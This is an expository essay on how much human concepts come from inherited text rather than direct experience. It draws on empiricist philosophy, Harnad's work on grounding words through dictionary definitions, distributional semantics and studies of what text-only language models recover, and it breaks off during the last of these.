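# How much human concepts depend on inherited text rather than direct experience

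## The question and the terms it needs

People form concepts from two broad sources. One is direct experience, meaning what they perceive, do and feel themselves. The other is language, meaning what others tell them in speech or writing. Philosophers have argued over how much each contributes since at least the seventeenth century, and psychologists and AI researchers later joined the argument.

A concept is a mental capacity to think about a kind of thing, such as lemons, or about an individual, such as Napoleon. Theorists disagree about what this capacity is. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe three main candidates (mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as word meanings) and note that readers can rephrase most questions about concepts to suit whichever view they prefer.

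A large share of people's conceptual knowledge probably comes from language. In *Concepts in human adults*, the psychologist James Hampton suggests that adults probably acquire most of their more advanced conceptual knowledge verbally, with no direct experience of the thing itself. For example, everything he knows about the causes, symptoms and transmission of malaria comes from verbal accounts. This is his judgement, and he gives no count to support it.

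A literate adult's concepts draw on direct experience and inherited text to different degrees. One such adult has seen, cut and tasted lemons, but she read that sailors once took lemon juice against scurvy. She has never perceived an electron and learned about electrons from a physics teacher and a textbook. Napoleon died long before she was born, so she knows of him through lessons, books, portraits and a film or two. She may have felt grief when a grandparent died; if not, she knows it from novels and from watching other people. Fairness is the hardest of these to classify, because she felt cheated over slices of cake before she could read but learned notions like a fair trial through words.

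### Three tests of having a concept

These cases are hard to sort partly because "having a concept" can mean several abilities. A person may be able to recognise instances, such as the lemon in a bowl of fruit. She may be able to draw inferences, for example that a lemon grew on a plant because it is a fruit. She may also be able to refer to lemons, which means that her word or thought is about them.

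Recognition and inference can come apart in ordinary life. Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*, imagine a bookish scientist who knows all there is to know about a rare tropical flower but has trouble recognising one, never having seen it. They also imagine someone who is very good at telling primroses from other flowers and knows next to nothing about primroses. (They call the power to match words with perceived things "referential" ability; it corresponds to the recognition test here.)

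Brain damage can more sharply separate the ability to name things from the ability to relate words to each other. Marconi and colleagues review the case of JB, who could name only 45.5% of the things he saw. He was right 70% of the time when he had to match a word to one of several pictures that looked alike and had related meanings. Yet he made no errors in matching words to definitions or to related words. The opposite pattern is rarer. A patient known as ORL named objects and pictures almost perfectly (95–100%) but got only 12% right on a word association task. Another patient, with Alzheimer's disease, named every picture correctly but scored 79% and 67% on two tests of naming from a definition, on which healthy people scored at least 87%.

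These cases can be explained without assuming that a concept has two separable halves. JB may have trouble getting from vision to a store of knowledge that is itself intact. One explanation of cases like ORL's is that the brain has a direct route from the look of a thing to its name, which bypasses meaning. If so, her naming shows that a person can pass a recognition test with very little understanding. Her score of only 48% when matching pictures with other pictures fits this reading. In healthy volunteers, Marconi and colleagues found that both sorts of task activated a large common network. Tasks using only words added activity in the left temporal lobe, and tasks using pictures added activity in the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in processing objects. A later article, *Inferential and referential competence*, still describes the neural basis of the inferential side as particularly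 puzzling.

A person can use a word to refer to something even when they do poorly on both of the other tests. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He also knew too little about elms for inference to help, since all he associated with them was that they are common deciduous trees. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. Putnam explained this as a division of labour in which some speakers can identify elms, or test gold, and everyone else uses the word with the meaning that the experts' practice gives it. This reliance is called deference, and some words require more of it than others. The ordinary description of a lemon is usually enough to recognise one, but all that most people know of molybdenum may be that it is a metal.

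Putnam said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, and concluded that what he referred to by "elm" depended on something outside his head. But a man who wonders whether elms are dying out is wondering about elms, however little he knows about them. That seems enough to count as a minimal way of having the concept, even though someone who agrees with Putnam could say that reference shows little more than membership of a speech community.

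Philosophers also disagree about whether recognizing something is enough to have a concept of it. Robert Brandom compares animals' ability to tell things apart to a thermometer, which responds reliably to heat without inferring anything. Margolis and Laurence reply that animals do far more than detect things. Some birds store food in thousands of places, keep track of which items are perishable, and retrieve those first. If that counts as inference, at least some concepts need no language.

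### Text, speech and imitation

"Learned from words" also requires a distinction between inherited text and inherited language. Inherited text is written language that other people produced, mostly earlier. Inherited language includes text, speech and sign. Imitation without words is neither. A child who learns to peel a lemon by watching her father has learned from someone else, but not through language.

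People may acquire a single concept by several of these routes. Margolis and Laurence mention purgatory, which people learn about from books, stories and sermons. A villager who could not read might have learned the concept entirely from speech, although the preacher drew on texts. Pictures are a further complication, because the literate adult would recognise Napoleon in a painting from having seen other paintings of him, which is neither reading about him nor meeting him.

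These distinctions guard against crediting text with what people would have learned from talk anyway, and against crediting language with habits, such as taking turns, that children can pick up partly by watching. Schooling makes the distinctions hard to apply in practice. Hampton points out that people in most of the developed world spend at least ten to twelve years in full-time education, where teachers mix books, talk and demonstration.

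### Four kinds of dependence

The plainest way a concept can depend on words is in its origin, when the person actually learned it from words. Negative numbers are an example. Hampton notes that some textbook writers in the mid-1700s still rejected the idea of multiplying two negative numbers. Schoolchildren now grasp it quickly because someone explains it to them.

A stronger claim is that the person could not have learned the concept in any other way. The fact that a pupil was taught negative numbers does not establish this, since some mathematician must have worked them out without a teacher. But almost no pupil could realistically reinvent them. Similarly, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) remark in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that very few people could invent number words but nearly everyone readily learns them. The claim therefore has to specify whether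 it is about one learner in one lifetime or the whole species over centuries.

A third claim, about content, is that the concept consists partly of words. The legal concept of murder is a plausible example, because lawyers decide what counts as murder by interpreting a formula, the unlawful killing of a person with "malice aforethought". Whether the claim also holds for a concept like electron depends on one's theory of concepts. Under what psychologists call the theory theory, a concept's content is its role in a body of beliefs, and a person who learned physics from a book acquired those beliefs as sentences. Under a rival view, atomism, content depends on the concept's connection with the world, which the sentences only helped to establish. Even the theory theory doesn't imply that the concept is made of words. That conclusion requires a further view, held by some philosophers, that part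 of human thinking takes place in a natural language such as English.

Dependence may also concern justification, when a person's reasons for a belief rest on testimony, meaning what other people tell her. This can vary independently of where she got the concept. A child may first hear that lemons are sour and then taste one, after which she no longer needs anyone's word for it. The same child may recognise lemons by sight but have only testimony for her belief that they prevent scurvy.

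How much human concepts depend on inherited text varies with the test used and the kind of dependence in question, so two writers could give very different figures for the share that comes from words and both be right. For example, a literate adult's concept of a lemon depends very little on text if the test is recognition and the question is where the concept came from. It depends on text a great deal if the test is what she can infer about the fruit's history and chemistry, and the question is what justifies those inferences.

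### The empiricist claim

Empiricism, the classical position in this debate, allows that words can teach us much. John Locke (1690), in *An essay concerning human understanding*, held that the names of complex ideas can all be defined and the names of simple ideas cannot. He mentions a quick argument that some words must lack definitions, since defining every word in a definition by further words would never end. (A modern descendant of this worry is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols could get meaning from nothing except other symbols.) To show which words cannot be defined, Locke used a different argument. A definition explains the meaning of one word through several others, each of which stands for a different idea. A simple idea has no parts for these words to stand for, so its name cannot be defined.

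Locke's examples are still used. He invites doubters to see whether any words can give them the taste of a pineapple. He concedes that comparisons with familiar tastes will bring them closer, but only by calling up ideas they already have. He tells of a studious blind man who thought long about colour words and announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Words can explain a statue to a blind man, though, because touch has already given him the idea of shape. Someone who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can understand the word perfectly from a description of the bow's size, shape and order of colours, but the same description would fail with a person born blind.

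David Hume (1739), in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, made this a general law of the mind. He called sensations and emotions, as they first occur, impressions, and the fainter copies used in thinking ideas. He claimed that every simple idea copies an earlier simple impression. He argued that simple ideas and simple impressions always come in matching pairs, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an exception. He reasoned that such a regular pairing could not be chance, so one must cause the other, and that impressions must be the cause because they always come first. As confirmation, he cited people born blind or deaf, who in his view lack the corresponding ideas as well as the sensations. A complex idea, however, need not copy an earlier complex impression. Hume could imagine the New Jerusalem, with golden pavements and ruby walls, without having seen any such city.

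Hume then gave an exception to his own rule. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When he sees all the other blues arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices a gap. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could form the idea of the missing shade from his own imagination, but he dismissed the case as too singular to disturb his rule. It seems less singular than he claimed, since the same reasoning ought to apply to a missing note in a scale. The case seems to show that a rich enough set of neighbouring experiences can stand in for a missing one. That weakens the rule for people who already have the relevant sense, but it doesn't help someone who has never seen any colour. Experiments with people born blind bear more directly on that situation.

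Empiricism of this sort requires the simple parts of thought to come from experience, but largely allows people to learn from a book how to combine them. Locke and Hume could accept that a person learned thousands of concepts entirely by description, provided she had already experienced their simple parts. On Hume's scheme, the concept of grief requires some earlier experience of feeling. Someone who has known sadness and attachment but never lost anybody could form the concept from those parts only if grief is complex, and Hume does not settle there whether it is.

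Abstract concepts are a harder problem. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a modern version of the view, in which all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of those copies. Margolis and Laurence object that nobody has shown which sensory representations could make up truth, democracy or the number nineteen. Prinz once suggested that the concept of "or" might be based on feelings of hesitation, though he seems to prefer to treat logical concepts as mental operations. Fairness seems at least as hard to explain. The concept may come partly from the feeling of being cheated, but that feeling doesn't determine which of two tax systems is fairer.

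Locke's argument also depends on a premise that the three tests put in doubt. He took the meaning of a word to be an idea in the speaker's mind, so a blind man, who lacks the visual idea of scarlet, could not understand "scarlet". On Putnam's account, the blind man refers to scarlet as well as anyone does. He can also draw inferences about it, such as that it is a shade of red, but he cannot recognise it by sight. If Locke's argument works, he showed that words cannot supply the sensation, but he would need a further argument to show that nobody can have the concept without that sensation.

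### Acquaintance and description

Napoleon raises a different problem, because the missing contact is with a particular man. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, Bertrand Russell (1912) defined acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, which requires no inference and no knowledge of truths about it. He thought people were acquainted with their present sensations, things they remember, their own thoughts and feelings, and general qualities such as whiteness. In his view, they know everything else only by description, as the one thing that fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". They know even the table in front of them this way, as the cause of certain sensations.

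Russell used Bismarck as his example. Most people think of Bismarck through some description, such as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. To know anything about him beyond what follows from that description, they need a link to something with which they are acquainted, and Russell says that the link is usually "a testimony heard or read". So learning about Bismarck does involve direct experience, but of printed words and voices rather than of Bismarck himself. Russell's basic principle was that people can understand a statement only if they are acquainted with every constituent of it. Description lets them get beyond their private experience while keeping to that principle.

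Treating names in this way has a well-known difficulty. Margolis and Laurence report an argument of Saul Kripke's about the logician Kurt Gödel, whom many people know only as the discoverer of the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmitt made the discovery and Gödel stole it. If the name meant "the discoverer", people who say "Gödel" would then be talking about Schmitt, and Kripke thought it obvious that they are not. In his view, the name refers through a causal connection with the man himself, though later researchers have questioned whether everyone shares this intuition. Russell did allow for very thin descriptions, such as "the man whose name was Julius Caesar". A description of that kind would still pick out Gödel in the Schmitt case, because it relies entirely on how other people have used the name.

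### Concepts from neither source

Nativists hold that some concepts are innate, so experience and words cannot account for all of them. Jerry Fodor made the most extreme argument. He said that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what falls under it, but that a learner cannot frame the correct hypothesis without already using the concept. She can avoid this problem when the concept is complex, by assembling it from parts. But Fodor argued that most concepts behind single words have no parts, and concluded that nearly all of them are innate, which would mean that no book could teach a reader a basic concept.

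Few people accepted the conclusion. Fodor himself later dropped the claim of innateness and suggested that people acquire concepts through biological processes that psychology cannot describe. Margolis and Laurence respond with the example of purgatory. People's concepts vary with the surrounding culture, and sermons can pass on the concept of purgatory only to someone who makes sense of them, which looks a good deal like learning. Milder nativists accept that people learn a great deal, but hold that inborn systems, each suited to a particular subject matter, guide much of this learning. If they are right, part of what a reader seems to get from a text comes from these inborn systems.

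### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that learns to predict text. In the main stage of training, as Lupyan and colleagues describe it, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting, but predicting varied text well at very large scale takes much more. Lupyan and colleagues argue that the network comes to model some of the world that the text describes. They compare this to human intelligence, which also draws on abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. After the main stage, developers add supervised training, such as examples of how to summarise a document. A text-only model, one that receives no images,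 sound or other sensor data, is the nearest thing there is to a learner with inherited text and no direct experience of what the text is about. The leading systems of 2026 also learn from images and go through post-training on examples, ratings and tasks, so their successes cannot by themselves show what text alone can teach.

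## Learning words from definitions

A reader who meets an unknown word can look it up, along with any unknown words in its definition. But if she knew none of the words in the dictionary, her search would eventually lead back to words she had already looked up, because the dictionary is finite, and she would have learned nothing. Locke mentioned a similar problem in passing, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad devoted a 1990 paper to it, calling it the symbol grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts that he compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary.

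Harnad was originally concerned with AI. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he asked how the symbols a program manipulates could be meaningful in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret its output. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his answer, the system would first learn to sort what it perceives into categories and name some of them, and it could then build every other expression by combining those names.

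*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the German word "Schadenfreude", which an English speaker can learn from the definition "glee at another's misfortune" if she knows what those words mean. She may have learned "misfortune" from a definition too, but she must have learned some words another way, probably including "glee". The paper also allows for one kind of word that definitions cannot teach, the name of a new sensation, such as the colour ochre or an acetic smell. Locke made a similar point about the taste of pineapple.

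Since 2008, Harnad and his colleagues in Montreal have used dictionaries to estimate how many words a person would have to learn without definitions before they could learn the rest from definitions.

### Reducing a dictionary to its kernel

They represent a dictionary as a directed graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to every word whose definition contains it. They assume that a reader can learn a word from its definition only if she already knows every word in the definition.

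A dictionary's kernel is the set of words left after repeatedly removing any word that no remaining definition uses. For example, a six-word dictionary might define "big" and "small" in terms of each other, "animal" and "alive" in terms of each other, "dog" as a big animal, and "puppy" as a small dog. No definition uses "puppy", so we can remove it. Then no remaining definition uses "dog", so we can remove that too. The other four words each appear in a remaining definition, so they form the kernel. Every dictionary has exactly one kernel, and anyone who knows its words can learn the others from their definitions, starting with the last word removed and working backwards.

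A reader needs to know only part of the kernel to learn the rest. If she knows "big" and "animal", she can look up "small" and "alive", then "dog", and finally "puppy". "Big" alone would not be enough, because "animal" and "alive" are defined in terms of each other. She needs one word from each pair, so two of the six words suffice, and there are four ways to choose them. Each choice is a minimal grounding set.

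Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) proved in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* that, in any dictionary, a set of known words is enough to learn all the rest if and only if it contains at least one word from every loop of definitions. If a reader knows no word in some loop, she can't learn any of them first, because each depends on the one before it. If she knows a word from every loop, the unknown words contain no complete loop, so at least one of them has a definition made up entirely of words she knows. She can learn that word, and the same argument then applies to the words that are left. Mathematicians call a set that includes a point from every loop a feedback vertex set, so a minimal grounding set is a minimum feedback vertex set.

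The kernel divides into groups of words, and within each group a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. The core consists of the group or groups whose definitions use no words from outside, and the remaining groups are called satellites. In the six-word dictionary, both pairs belong to the core. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2009) gives a 14-word example that has satellites. "No" and "not" define each other and form the core. "Good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good", and "light" and "dark" work the same way. These two pairs are satellites because their definitions rely on "not". Someone who knows only the core cannot learn "good", because she would first need "bad". Each minimal grounding set therefore contains one word from each of the three pairs, so there are eight possible sets.

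Finding a minimal set is much harder in a real dictionary. A word can belong to many overlapping loops, so whether it is worth including depends on which other words are in the set. The problem is NP-hard, which means computer scientists know of no method that solves every case quickly and doubt that one exists. Blondin Massé and colleagues showed that the problem can be solved separately for each group of interconnected words, since no loop passes from one group to another. This makes the problem manageable for the satellites, but most of the core is a single enormous group.

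### Results for real dictionaries

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed two dictionaries for learners of English, Cambridge and Longman, and two larger works, Merriam-Webster and the lexical database WordNet. Using optimisation software, they found minimal sets for the two learners' dictionaries, but after several days they had found only nearly minimal sets for the larger two.

| Dictionary | Words (first meanings only) | Kernel | Core | Core as share of kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
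|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 90% | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 77% | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 73% | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 65% | 1,094 |

The kernel is about 10% of each dictionary, and the core averages about 75% of the kernel. The smallest grounding sets contain between 1% and 2% of each dictionary's words, drawn partly from the core and partly from the satellites. The two learners' dictionaries were supposed to define everything using a controlled vocabulary of about 2,000 words, though they didn't always keep to it. The smallest grounding sets are less than a quarter of that size.

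The percentages make the result look more striking than it is, because nearly half the words in Merriam-Webster and WordNet are scientific terms such as names of plants, animals and tissues. Few other definitions are likely to use these words, so they enlarge the dictionary but add little to the grounding set. The researchers also ran an online game in which players defined a word, then defined every word they had used, until no word was left undefined. The resulting dictionaries averaged 182 words, of which 93% were in the kernel and 18% in a minimal set.

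The counts also depend on the method. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, an earlier paper by Picard, Lord and colleagues, reported minimal sets of about half the kernel, including one of 2,254 words for Longman. The later paper reported a minimal set of 452 words for the same dictionary, and a kernel half as large as before.

Both analyses used only the first meaning of each word. Blondin Massé and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with Longman's definition of the musical term "dominant" as the fifth note of a scale of eight notes. Longman lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one is not the most common. A program that uses only first meanings would connect "dominant" to the wrong meaning of "scale".

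The calculations also ignore grammar and leave out function words such as "if" and "the". Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that function words can be left out because they have rules of use but do not refer to anything, so the grounding problem does not arise for them. He estimates that the other words, called content words, make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. However, a reader must understand function words and grammar to follow a definition. For example, "person", "pay" and "work" could define either an employer or an employee, and only the grammar shows who pays whom. So a person who knew only the 373 words in the Cambridge set could not learn the rest of the dictionary.

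### Are the grounding words learned first?

If people learn the grounding words through direct experience, they should learn these words early, and many of the words should name things they can perceive. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues tested this with existing ratings of how concrete words are and the age at which people learn them. In all four dictionaries, people learned core words earliest on average, then satellite words, then the rest. The differences were fairly small, and the age differences shrank considerably when the researchers controlled for word frequency.

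The researchers suggest that grounding words are learned young because people acquire their meanings in a fundamentally different way. A more ordinary explanation is that lexicographers try to write definitions using common words, which children tend to learn first. This would produce the same pattern even if children learned all their words in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data what causes what.

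The results for concreteness fit the prediction less well. Satellite words were more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, but core words were not. Picard, Lord and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that core words were more concrete than satellite words. The later paper contradicts itself on the minimal sets. Its text describes the core words in these sets as less concrete than other core words, but a chart caption describes them as more concrete.

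Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) revisited the question in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, using eight English dictionaries. They built one set of graphs in the usual way and another from definitions translated into a notation that separates the senses of a word, such as "admonish" meaning to warn and "admonish" meaning to scold. Reducing the ordinary graphs had no obvious effect on how early the remaining words are learned or how concrete they are. In the translated graphs, the remaining concepts were learned younger but were also more abstract. The translation discarded many definitions, and the researchers have not yet extracted minimal sets from either set of graphs.

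A more direct test would measure whether people learned each word through experience or through language. Psychologists have collected ratings of this, but the ratings covered too few words for Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues to use. The dictionary studies therefore give only weak evidence that people learn the grounding words by experience.

### From definable to learnable

The calculation assumes that a definition conveys the whole meaning of a word. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that it can. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look for something that all games have in common. Competition isn't common to all games, because patience has only one player. He concluded that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family.

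Jerry Fodor argued that even simple-looking definitions fail. An explosion in a paint factory could cover bystanders with paint without painting them, so "to paint" can't just mean "to cover with paint". Adding that a person must do the covering isn't enough, since a painter who dips her brush covers the bristles with paint but does not paint them. In experiments in the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. If a concept were simply a definition, every bird that met the definition should count equally.

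These are good reasons to reject the view that concepts are definitions, but a definition could still help someone acquire a concept that it doesn't fully capture. Harnad's side has relied on this point from the start. Blondin Massé and colleagues conceded in 2008 that definitions rarely state exact conditions for applying a word, but held that a definition only has to be close enough for most people to use the word correctly most of the time. In a more recent exchange with ChatGPT, published with his post *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad calls definitions "approximate kluges". He says they would have to be infinitely long to exclude every counterexample, except perhaps in logic and mathematics.

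This reply seems right when a reader looks up a single word whose definition uses words she knows well, but it is less convincing for a whole dictionary. Some words in Merriam-Webster are 14 steps of definition away from the kernel, and a reader who started with only a minimal set would first have to work out the rest of the kernel. If each definition is slightly wrong, the errors could accumulate. The rule that a reader must know every word in a definition is too strict, though. Blondin Massé and colleagues point out that people often understand a definition without knowing all its words, and suggest a version of the calculation that would require only a certain percentage of them.

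A person can also understand a definition and still fail to recognise the thing it defines, like the bookish scientist who has never seen the tropical flower he studies. Whether this happens depends on the definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues imagine a starving person who has to choose between edible mushrooms and poisonous toadstools that look similar. If someone tells her that the striped grey ones are poisonous, she can recognise them immediately, because she already knows what stripes and grey look like. They also define a "peekaboo-unicorn" as a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone points their senses or an instrument at it, so nobody could recognise one even though the definition is easy to understand.

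Blondin Massé and colleagues conclude that definitions can sometimes convey a word's sense, but "only the senses can reach the referent". Putnam would disagree, since he thought deferring to experts was enough to reach the referent. Harnad requires learners to be able to identify things themselves, at least for a basic stock of words.

Finally, the calculation shows what would be sufficient under its assumptions, but it provides little evidence about how people actually learn, because none of these studies involved teaching people words. A minimal set only has to break the loops of definition, so people may not be able to learn all its words by experience. In the six-word dictionary, "small" and "alive" work just as well as "big" and "animal", although a child might find "alive" harder to learn from examples.

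Harnad and his colleagues accept much of this. Picard, Lord and colleagues doubt that anyone relies on just one minimal set, and suggest that people may need some redundancy or may get by with gaps. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say people almost certainly do not learn one minimal set by experience and then everything else by definition. They expect people to combine experience and verbal instruction throughout their lives, but insist that the first words must come from experience.

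In his recent post, Harnad argues that as few as 1,000 content words, among those that children learn earliest, could be enough in principle for learning other words from definitions. He calls learning words from experience direct grounding and learning further words from definitions indirect grounding. For indirect grounding, the learner must already have grounded the words in the definition, but the source of the definition need not have, so a printed dictionary can teach a reader a new word without ever having perceived anything. Harnad argues that a language model can teach people in the same way, though he denies that it can ground words itself.

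The argument about circular definitions shows that people must get some meanings from a source other than definitions, but not that this source must be experience. Blondin Massé and colleagues allow that some of this grounding may be innate. Some may also come from language itself, since people can infer a word's meaning from the sentences in which it appears. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues distinguish such inference from being told what a word means, and their graphs do not measure how much people could learn by it.

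## Learning from patterns of word use

Someone who reads "She squeezed a calamansi over the fish, but he found it too sour" can guess without a definition that a calamansi is a citrus fruit. In 1954, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that the contexts in which a word occurs characterise it, a general principle that would explain such guesses. Researchers now call learning about a word's meaning from the other words it occurs with distributional learning. The reader already understands "sour" and "fish", but a computer can do something similar without understanding any words, starting with just counting.

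### From word counts to similar meanings

The simplest kind of program goes through a large body of text and counts how often each word occurs near each other word. Suppose it finds "lemon", "lime" and "brake" near three other words this many times (the numbers are invented):

| | juice | squeeze | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| lime | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| brake | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one direction for each column. The program compares two words by the angle between their arrows, usually measured by its cosine. With counts like these, the cosine is 0 if the words have no neighbours in common and 1 if they have the same neighbours in the same proportions.

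To calculate the cosine, we multiply the matching numbers in the two rows, add up the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For "lemon" and "lime", the sum is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees. "Lemon" and "brake" share only the neighbour "squeeze", so their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36, and the angle is about 69 degrees. The cosine for "lime" and "brake" is 0.48. Angles are more useful than raw counts because some words are much more common than others. If every count for "lemon" were ten times larger, its arrow would be longer but would point the same way.

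The program can find that "lemon" and "lime" are similar even if no sentence contains both, but it hasn't learned what a lemon is. If someone replaced every word in the text with an arbitrary code number, all the angles would stay the same. Much like Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary, the program can relate words to each other but needs something else to connect them to the world.

Most modern systems predict words instead of counting them. Each system starts by giving every word a list of random numbers. It uses the lists to predict which words occur together and adjusts the numbers after each error. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar lists, because similar lists produce similar predictions. Language models also learn by prediction, but the numbers they compute for a word depend on the rest of the passage. "Scale" can therefore get different numbers in a sentence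 about music and one about fish.

Distributional learning has trouble with opposites, which tend to occur in the same sentences. A towel can be dry or wet, but people rarely call one "waterless". In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 349 sensory adjectives, each with a synonym and an opposite, and checked whether various models' numerical representations placed the adjective closer to its synonym. The best model they tested, an older text-only system called BERT, was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many models put "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless", and "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". The difference between wet and dry is obvious to anyone who has touched a wet towel, but it has less effect on which words appear nearby.

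### Learning about a word from text that doesn't contain it

Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, used distributional learning to explain a puzzle about children's vocabulary. They estimated that a typical American seventh grader, aged about 12, learns the meanings of 10 to 15 words a day. She learns less than one of these through direct instruction, and she can't learn many from conversation because she already knows almost all the words people use in speech. That leaves reading, but studies of children reading school texts found that they learn only about one word for every 20 paragraphs. A child who reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day should therefore learn fewer than three words. Landauer and Dumais concluded that she must be learning many words on days when she doesn't encounter them.

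They proposed that reading about some words can improve a child's knowledge of others, and they built a model called latent semantic analysis to show how this could work. The model starts with a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph, and each cell shows how many times the word appears in that paragraph. It then adjusts the counts so that repetitions within a paragraph matter less and words spread evenly across many paragraphs, such as "the", carry little weight. Finally, it replaces each row with a shorter list of perhaps 300 numbers, chosen to reproduce the original table as closely as possible.

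Landauer and Dumais attribute most of the model's power to this last step, which they explain by analogy. Jack looks down from a hill at three houses and estimates the distances between them for Jill over the telephone. He says that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill can draw a triangle with these measurements. Then Jack mentions that all three houses are on one straight road. The two shorter distances must now add up to the longest, so Jill changes her estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing that the houses fit into one dimension lets her use each estimate to correct the others.

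Fitting thousands of words into 300 dimensions has a similar effect. "Gears" and "brakes" may rarely appear in the same paragraph, but both appear with "cars", so the model gives them similar lists of numbers. Each word's position depends on the positions of all the others, so a new paragraph about cars and brakes can improve the position of "gears" without mentioning gears. "Gears" must still appear somewhere in the text, since a word that never appears has no row in the table.

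Landauer and Dumais tested the model with multiple-choice questions about synonyms. It improved about as much per paragraph of text as schoolchildren do. Most of what it learned came from indirect inference rather than from words appearing together.

This shows that text contains more information about word meanings than its individual sentences seem to offer. It is weaker evidence about how children learn. Landauer and Dumais acknowledge that a model can match human performance without working in the same way. Theirs ignores word order, for instance, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. The original puzzle may also have more ordinary explanations. A child who knows "kind" can probably work out "unkindness" the first time she sees it on a test. A synonym test also measures whether a person can relate words to each other, so a high score doesn't show that she could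 recognise what the words stand for.

### What text-only models can recover

Researchers can use language models to measure how much information text contains. If a text-only model learns something about lemons, the information must have been in its training text. People may not learn it the same way, particularly since these models train on far more text than anyone could read. A model's failure to learn something is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent from the text or the model may have failed to extract it.

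Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor because the questions don't mention a particular sense or movement. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

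The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. When asked how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings do. Each model rated the words four times.

Xu and colleagues first compared the models' average ratings with the human averages, using a correlation that is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On most of the non-sensorimotor qualities, the correlations were above 0.5. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, but only 0.64 for how exciting a word is. In all four models, correlations were significantly lower for the senses and actions taken together. Some were still fairly high, such as GPT-4's 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for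 actions with the hand or arm.

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how much people agree with each other, so the researchers also calculated the correlation between pairs of people who had rated the same words, and between each person and each run of a model. They then counted the qualities on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

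| Model | Images in main training? | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for every success on the senses and actions. The test is also easier than it may seem, because people's ratings are idiosyncratic and a model that gives typical answers can agree with a person more than another person does. But small samples probably don't explain the drop across the columns. The researchers had far fewer pairs of people for the senses and actions (105 and 196, compared with 22,730 for the other qualities), which should have made it harder to show that a model fell short.

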